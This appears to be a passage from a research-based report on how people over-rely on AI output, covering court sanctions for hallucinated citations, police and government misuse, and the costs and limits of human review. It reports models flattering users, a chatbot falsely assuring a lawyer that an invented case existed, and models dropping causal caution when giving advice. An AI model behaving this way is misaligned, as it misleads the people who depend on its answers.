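Checking answers takes effort, and most checks find no error. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 answers and each check takes five minutes, a person who checks every answer will spend more than four hours for each error found. With a more accurate assistant, each error takes even longer to find, so the person has less reason to keep checking. People are also usually using an assistant to finish a task rather than to test a claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin,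 2026) describes an experiment on choosing a car in which people found AI search more satisfying than conventional search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

An AI tool's good record does not always make people less watchful, at least in the short term. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. Errors did reduce people's willingness to use a tool in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong, and then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

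The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have expected it to work less well for them because they had to write their own instructions. But their bids fell by much less than the success rate did. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

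Time pressure makes it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. The limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% against 74.6%). When people with the limit consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit. An officer with a full waiting room might suspect that the income limit is wrong and still not have time to find the correct one.

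Sycophancy adds to the problem because people trust a model that agrees with them. A Stanford study in *Science*, summarised by daily.dev, tested 11 leading models on advice about personal relationships. The models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. Participants who talked to agreeable models became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and they rated those models as more trustworthy. Personal quarrels differ from benefit rules, but an officer who asks an assistant to confirm a refusal she has already drafted may also become more convinced that she is right.

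### Do warnings and expressions of doubt help?

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. This is the easiest remedy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that it has the weakest and most mixed evidence. They reviewed studies relevant to advisers that organisations offer, such as a shop's chatbot or a hospital's assistant, but most of the evidence comes from similar tasks because few studies had tested such advisers directly. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice no differently from students who saw no notice.

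Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. A benefits office would therefore probably do better with "This assistant sometimes gives last year's income limits" than with "Check important information", though the evidence for such specific notices is still thin. None of the studies compared topics where errors are common with topics where they are rare, so nobody knows whether people are naturally more careful about some kinds of content.

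A model can also express doubt in the answer itself. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them did not know enough to find a better answer. An expression of doubt is most useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

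Models often leave out doubts when people ask them what to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with questions about six business scenarios. In each scenario, two things were correlated, such as AI use and better results, but there wasn't enough evidence that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of their answers to academic questions, but in only 7% to 18% of their answers to requests for practical advice.

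A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could therefore express the doubt, but the user had to know to ask. Anyone about to act on a model's advice can likewise ask what the evidence does not establish.

### Sources, signals and feedback

Sources should help because they make an answer easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues found that they tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations are less useful. They can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test, and they can make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

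However, a source can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did.

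These numbers are small, and the physicians may have been quicker to see support for answers they already found convincing. But the benefits officer could find the same reassurance in last year's SNAP notice.

Another approach is to mark the answers that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

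Other models had a good chance of spotting the errors because the researchers had inserted them on purpose. But models share many of the mistakes they make on their own, and a shared mistake would get a green light. That could make a physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis than no light would.

Feedback may help people learn when to doubt a chatbot. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. This suggests the feedback mattered more than the money, though neither experiment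 tested feedback alone. An office rarely learns straight away whether a decision was right, but it could add past cases with known answers to officers' work and show them how they did.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also form their own view before they look at the AI's answer, which gives them something to compare it with. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this on every question and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the assistant contradicted. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether physicians would have given up more correct answers that way. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they used it as a first or second opinion, so forming a view first may matter less than expected.

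The comparison is useful only if the person also keeps their own view out of the conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a model may later repeat a diagnosis the clinician mentioned as if it came from independent analysis. The clinician would then mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

This remedy works better for judgements than for facts. The officer can read a file and decide whether the applicant seems reliable before she opens the AI summary. But she can't form an independent opinion about an income limit. She either knows it or has to look it up, after which she no longer needs the assistant's figure.

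### When people reject good advice

Making people more suspicious also leads them to reject advice that would have helped them. In the dermatology study, physicians failed to adopt the assistant's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong (36%), almost the same as the rate at which they gave up correct answers. Because the assistant was right much more often than it was wrong, physicians ended up with more wrong answers from relying on it too little than from relying on it too much.

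The value of suspicion depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues found that people with a negative view of AI were more accurate than people with a positive one, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so suspicion was unusually useful. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, while a trusting person catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four in seven answers are wrong, the sceptic judges 80% of all answers correctly and the trusting person 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic still judges 80% correctly, but the trusting person judges 88.5% correctly. An office might still prefer the sceptic if a missed error would cost a family its food money and a needless check would take only a few minutes.

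Members of the public can fail to benefit from good advice even when they ask for it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

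When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All three models are now old, but a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily solve the problems found in the conversations.

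In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users left important details out of their first message, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still named a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. This was partly because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions that users finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 39%. Users accepted some suggestions and rejected others, but they could not tell which were correct.

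The models' inconsistency made wrong answers harder to notice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One reply correctly advised emergency care, while the other advised lying down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from a single reply that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. Vals AI's test of benefits advice also uses simulated applicants, so a high score does not show how well a real applicant, or the officer helping her, would do with the same model.

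## What has happened when unchecked output was acted on?

Most of the evidence about people acting on false AI output comes from courts. A lawyer's opponent has a reason to check every citation, and if one is invented, the judge can question the lawyer under oath and publish the answers. There are less detailed records of cases involving a British police force and a US government agency.

### Mata v. Avianca

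In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that deadline.

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge in the case, Castel (2023), reconstructed what Schwartz did next. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy extends the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", it made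 cases up. In asking this way, he assumed that such cases existed, just as someone who asks "How long must new residents wait?" assumes there is a waiting period.

At least six of the decisions did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. It first described a claim over a man's death, then a claim by a passenger the airline had not allowed to board, and it stopped without a conclusion. Another fake decision cited itself as a precedent.

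Two lawyers could have caught this. Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. Because Schwartz was not admitted to that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

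Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge couldn't find several of them either and ordered copies. The two lawyers responded with excerpts that also came from ChatGPT, and they admitted the truth only on 25 May 2023, 12 weeks after the first filing. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was in the main legal databases.

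Schwartz first claimed that he had used ChatGPT only to "supplement" his research, but conceded under questioning that it had been his research. The output was therefore the sole basis of the legal argument, even though two lawyers had handled it. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after the challenge. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, the lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to each judge named in the fake opinions.

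### Real cases, false descriptions

*How AI introduces errors into your documents*, in Advocate Magazine, points out that an entirely invented court case is the easiest kind of error to catch. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Fan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models with web search.

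Such an error got through in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, to help draft and condense the arguments, and left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The brief cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who run an organisation almost always have a personal financial stake in it. The judge explained in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

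The opposing lawyers reported invented citations and quotations five days after the filing. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but it kept false statements of law and only removed the quotation marks around them. He also complained that his opponents should have discussed the problem with him first. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She added that lawyers cannot pass their duty to check on to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. She later fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports. His clients still won the point in dispute, although Will knew of the errors when she ruled.

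*Perconti* is a real case, so checking only whether it exists would not flag it, and somebody has to read it. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and then told the court, without mentioning AI, that he had submitted a draft by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that he had intentionally breached his duty of honesty to the court.

### How many cases, and what happens to the lawyers?

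In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

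The number of cases per quarter is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The fall may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older decisions. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases listed on 10 October. Another 150 have been added since then, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older.

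Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill AI counted in October, 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64 of the 100 entries involve people representing themselves, 18 involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed errors, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

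Professionals handling major cases have made the same mistake. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report on at least 25 cases from 2026, including a $21 million dispute between two oil companies in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes another *Guardian* report, which says a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response shown during an internet search, so a person can pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot.

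Courts pay close attention to what lawyers do after someone points out the error. The table covers the two cases above, two that Vaquill AI describes, and a Delaware federal ruling by Judge Choe-Groves (2026).

| Case | Response to the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Stood by the invented cases | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204 |
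| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, 2026 | Removed only the quotation marks | $2,500 |
| Delaware federal case, August 2026 | Acknowledged how serious the error was | Warning |

The penalty depends on the number of fake citations as well as on candour. The median amount in the database for US lawyers is $3,000, which is small for a law firm, and the amounts can include the opponent's legal fees. Some judges impose harsher penalties. In February 2026, a Kansas federal judge fined a lawyer $5,000 over citations that ChatGPT had invented, revoked his admission to the court and told him to report himself to the disciplinary authorities, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

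### What lawyers now have to do

US courts have mostly dealt with invented decisions in filings under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Invented decisions do not count as existing law. Using AI is not itself a breach. Castel wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, and compared it to getting help from a junior lawyer, whose work the signing lawyer must also check.

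Some courts have added explicit duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement would cover *Perconti*. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use in every filing but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose the source of the error.

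The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Vaquill AI quotes, says that law firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. But a policy only works if people follow it. ComplexDiscovery describes a firm that told a court it banned staff from drafting legal documents with AI and trained them on the ban every year. The judges struck out its brief and referred the matter for discipline.

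Using a specialist product does not remove the duty to check its output. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by the publisher of the major legal database Westlaw. The court said the risk remains even with trusted suppliers.

### When the opponent doesn't catch it

Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a trial judge in Georgia sided with a party whose citations were apparently invented by AI. It was thought to be the first known ruling of its kind. Both safeguards that had worked in *Mata*, the opponent and the judge, failed here, and the false law had legal force until three appeal judges cancelled the order in June 2025.

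The first safeguard also weakens if both sides rely on AI, because a lawyer who hasn't read their own citations is unlikely to have read their opponent's. Amir (2026) reports in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv, whose supporters were not allowed to attend. West Midlands Police had sent a report to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which considered whether to keep the supporters out. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* says that the report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place.

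Officers could have checked this against a list of results in a few minutes. When MPs asked about the error, Chief Constable Craig Guildford, the head of the force, wrongly blamed a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that he wrote to them again in January 2026 and admitted that the match came from Microsoft's Copilot.

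Copilot was not the sole basis for the ban and may have made no difference. The police inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the report, including the imaginary match. The National (2026) lists others, such as an inflated number of Dutch police at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam and claims that linked fans to the Israeli army. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* also mentions poor record keeping. If the force had already made up its mind, it would have had little reason to question a match that supported its view, whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague.

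Hobbs (2026) argues in *Viewpoint* that the ban was harsh but justified despite the errors, because police had precedents from other matches. Guildford has since left the force. In August 2026, the police complaints body (IOPC, 2026) said it was investigating him, three officers and a member of staff.

Copilot was also used in an English assault case, where the problem was slanted output rather than invented facts. According to Bot Mutiny, an officer gave it interviews with the mother in the case and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal upheld the offender's four-year sentence but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

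### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026) explains that President Trump had ordered agencies to end programmes associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and that the endowment's staff first reviewed the grants. DOGE, the government's cost-cutting group, then used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted DEI. DOGE did not define DEI for ChatGPT, the judge noted in a ruling described in Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

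Without a definition of DEI, each of ChatGPT's answers depended on whatever the model associated with the term, and a reviewer had no standard for calling an answer right or wrong. The process could therefore fail even if ChatGPT invented nothing. The two DOGE employees who directed the cuts were in the best position to supply a definition, but in a recorded interview under oath, one of them seemed barely able to explain what DEI meant, according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*. The method became public only because scholars' and writers' organisations sued.

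Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere. She found that the cuts violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. According to PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government.

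The judge objected to choosing grants by viewpoint at all, so a perfectly accurate model would not have made the cuts lawful. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misclassifies grants. It is more relevant to responsibility, because the government could not shift the blame to the software it had used. After the ruling, it was still unclear whether the grant holders would get their money.

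### Why the counts give no error rate

The number of known cases depends on three things, only one of which is the quality of the models:

known cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a serious error × share of those errors caught

Suppose lawyers and litigants make a million AI-assisted filings. If 1% contain an invented case and courts catch a fifth of these, the database gains 2,000 entries. It also gains 2,000 if only 0.25% contain one and courts catch four fifths. Nobody knows the real rates, so we can't tell from the total which scenario is closer to the truth. Charlotin believes better models caused the recent fall in new entries, but entries would also fall if judges had grown tired of writing about the problem.

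Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate of one hallucination case per 41,000 lawsuits, or about 0.002%, by comparing the cases known at the time with about 40 million US lawsuits since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the rate includes only errors that were caught. Many of those lawsuits also presumably involved no AI, which makes the rate look lower than it is for people who use it.

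Successful uses are missing too. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work. When a trainee checks a citation and deletes it, no judge writes a decision about it. The database also can't show which product is safest. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it is also extremely popular, and the database lists no tool for about four fifths of the US cases involving lawyers.

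Misdescribed cases are probably underrepresented because they are harder to spot than invented ones. Errors outside the courts are probably underrepresented too. If the benefits office refuses the applicant with two children because of last year's income limit, nobody will record a mistake unless she or someone helping her looks up the new limit and appeals.

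## Is human review enough, and could a model ever decide alone?

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers handled the invented cases before they reached the judge, and neither checked that the cases were real. So adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the output. As models improve, human review may also make decisions worse if the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model.

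### Why not let the output settle the matter?

There are at least five arguments against using an output as the sole basis for a consequential decision, and more accurate models weaken only some of them.

One argument is that readers can't see the errors, because models write false statements as fluently as true ones. This matters less as accuracy rises and there are fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors are no easier to see, and people may check less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

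A model can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case. When 50 officers each make occasional slips, the wrong decisions are scattered, but a model that relies on last year's SNAP limit will wrongly refuse every otherwise eligible household of three that earns between $2,888 and $2,960. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations may buy the same system, which spreads the failure further. Greater accuracy makes such mistakes rarer, but a model that is right 99.9% of the time can still be wrong about everyone in a small group. If an office discovers a repeated mistake, it can find and correct all the affected cases together. However, a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, so offices mainly need testing and monitoring to catch it.

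The model may also lack facts about the person. A file can record that the applicant missed an interview without recording that her child was in hospital that day. Making the model better at reading files won't supply that fact, and a reviewer who reads only the same file won't know it either, so somebody has to ask her. A model could be used to ask her, but Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out important details when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot.

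The fourth argument is that people need reasons they can contest. If the refusal letter gives the applicant's income, the limit and its date, she or an adviser can look up the new notice and show that the decision is wrong. A letter with only "the system found you ineligible" gives her nothing to dispute. This argument applies even to a very accurate system, because an agency that decides a million cases with 99.9% accuracy still makes 1,000 mistakes. A model can write a reason for each decision, but its stated reasons can hide a bias, as Karvonen and Marks found, so the reasons should be facts and rules that someone else can check.

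Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. A model can't pay compensation or lose a licence, however accurate it is. But a law or contract can make an organisation liable without requiring a person to review every case, much as a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes even if no employee inspected them.

The last three arguments therefore hold however accurate the model is, but they don't by themselves require a reviewer for every decision. An agency could address them with an interview, a proper appeal and clear liability. The case for checking each output before anyone acts on it depends mostly on how many errors the check would prevent.

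### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making if:

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

Suppose a model is wrong in 4% of cases, each error costs someone $20,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Checking saves an average of 0.04 × $20,000 × 0.7 = $560 per case. If the check takes an hour of staff time and costs $50, it is worthwhile. The table varies the numbers in this invented example.

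| Situation | Error rate | Loss per error | Errors caught | Saved per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious decision, careful reviewer | 4% | $20,000 | 70% | $560 |
| Serious decision, reviewer who approves everything | 4% | $20,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Trivial decision, careful reviewer | 4% | $5 | 70% | $0.14 |
| Serious decision, much better model | 0.1% | $20,000 | 70% | $14 |

Choosing between two standard reminder letters is trivial, and nobody should spend an hour checking the choice. Paying a reviewer who approves everything saves the office nothing, whatever the stakes. For the serious decision, a $50 check costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.36%, or one case in 280. The error rate for benefits advice is probably much higher, since the chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 15% of its SNAP test questions wrong.

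This formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer overturns 3% of the correct outputs, and each of those errors also costs $20,000, the added loss is 0.96 × 0.03 × $20,000 = $576 per case. That is more than the $560 saved, so the review does slightly more harm than good even though it catches most of the model's errors.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A wrongful refusal costs the family its food money but may cost the agency nothing, so an agency that counts only its own losses will check too little. To save effort, an agency could have officers review every proposed refusal but only a sample of the approvals.

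### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Many governments allow algorithms in serious decisions if a person oversees them. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this condition often does harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

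In London, for example, police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges often departed from defendants' risk scores, but typically in harmful ways. They detained people whom the tool recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes a flawed system look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose to use the system were more responsible for the arrest than the officers who acted on one match.

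Courts can also set self-contradictory conditions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that may never change one has no purpose.

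That contradiction is easier to resolve for a language model's output than for a risk score. If an assistant points out a payslip that the officer overlooked, she may change her decision, but the payslip justifies the change. A risk score usually doesn't lead her to such evidence. Green's evidence comes largely from predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He is right that judging such a prediction can be harder than making one. But checking a citation is usually easier than finding one, so his pessimism applies less to facts an officer can verify than to judgements about whether an applicant is reliable.

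Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to ban algorithms altogether or leave decisions to them. If officials trust a system only because they expect people to overrule it often, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

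### Do people and AI do better together?

A reviewer is supposed to combine human judgement with the model's strengths, but experiments suggest that this often fails. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

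*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while teams gained when creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered generative AI and drew on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

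Human review may still be useful despite these averages. The "better of the two" is known only after the experiment, but an office has to choose in advance. Most of the studies probably tested people doing a task with AI help, rather than checking a finished output. The results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. In a benefits office, the assistant could search the regulations while the officer interviews the applicant.

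In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians using the assistant were right in 82.6% of decisions. Based on the published counts, the assistant's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on average by always accepting them. If they had followed the assistant only when it was right, they would have reached 94%. A good reviewer could therefore add a lot, but these physicians couldn't tell well enough when to trust the assistant.

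### Should doctors step aside?

Medicine now offers the most direct challenge to human review. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of medical experts. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83% of complex cases. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs.

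In these simulations, anyone who asked the right question could presumably get the necessary facts, whereas real patients forget symptoms or don't mention them. The doctors were also generalists, who would normally refer many complex cases to a specialist. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to fully explain such a large gap, so the claim that a doctor must always have the last word needs evidence.

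IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, for which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reviewed hundreds of studies. They concluded that AI alone is likely to do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors with AI. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on AI, and they suggest that doctors should perhaps eventually stop intervening. Emanuel says the forecast is for four years from now.

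John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the paper's conclusion. His association represents doctors, who have an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. A hospital can't learn from an average of simulated cases what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom, or who will notice if a software update makes the model worse.

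Results are less impressive for doctors using AI than for AI alone. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis in which language models modestly raised doctors' accuracy. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate. Emanuel and Khosla could cite both results in support of removing the doctor. Doctors rejecting good advice would also produce these results, and in that case presenting the advice better might help as much as removing the doctor.

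### Utah withdraws review in stages

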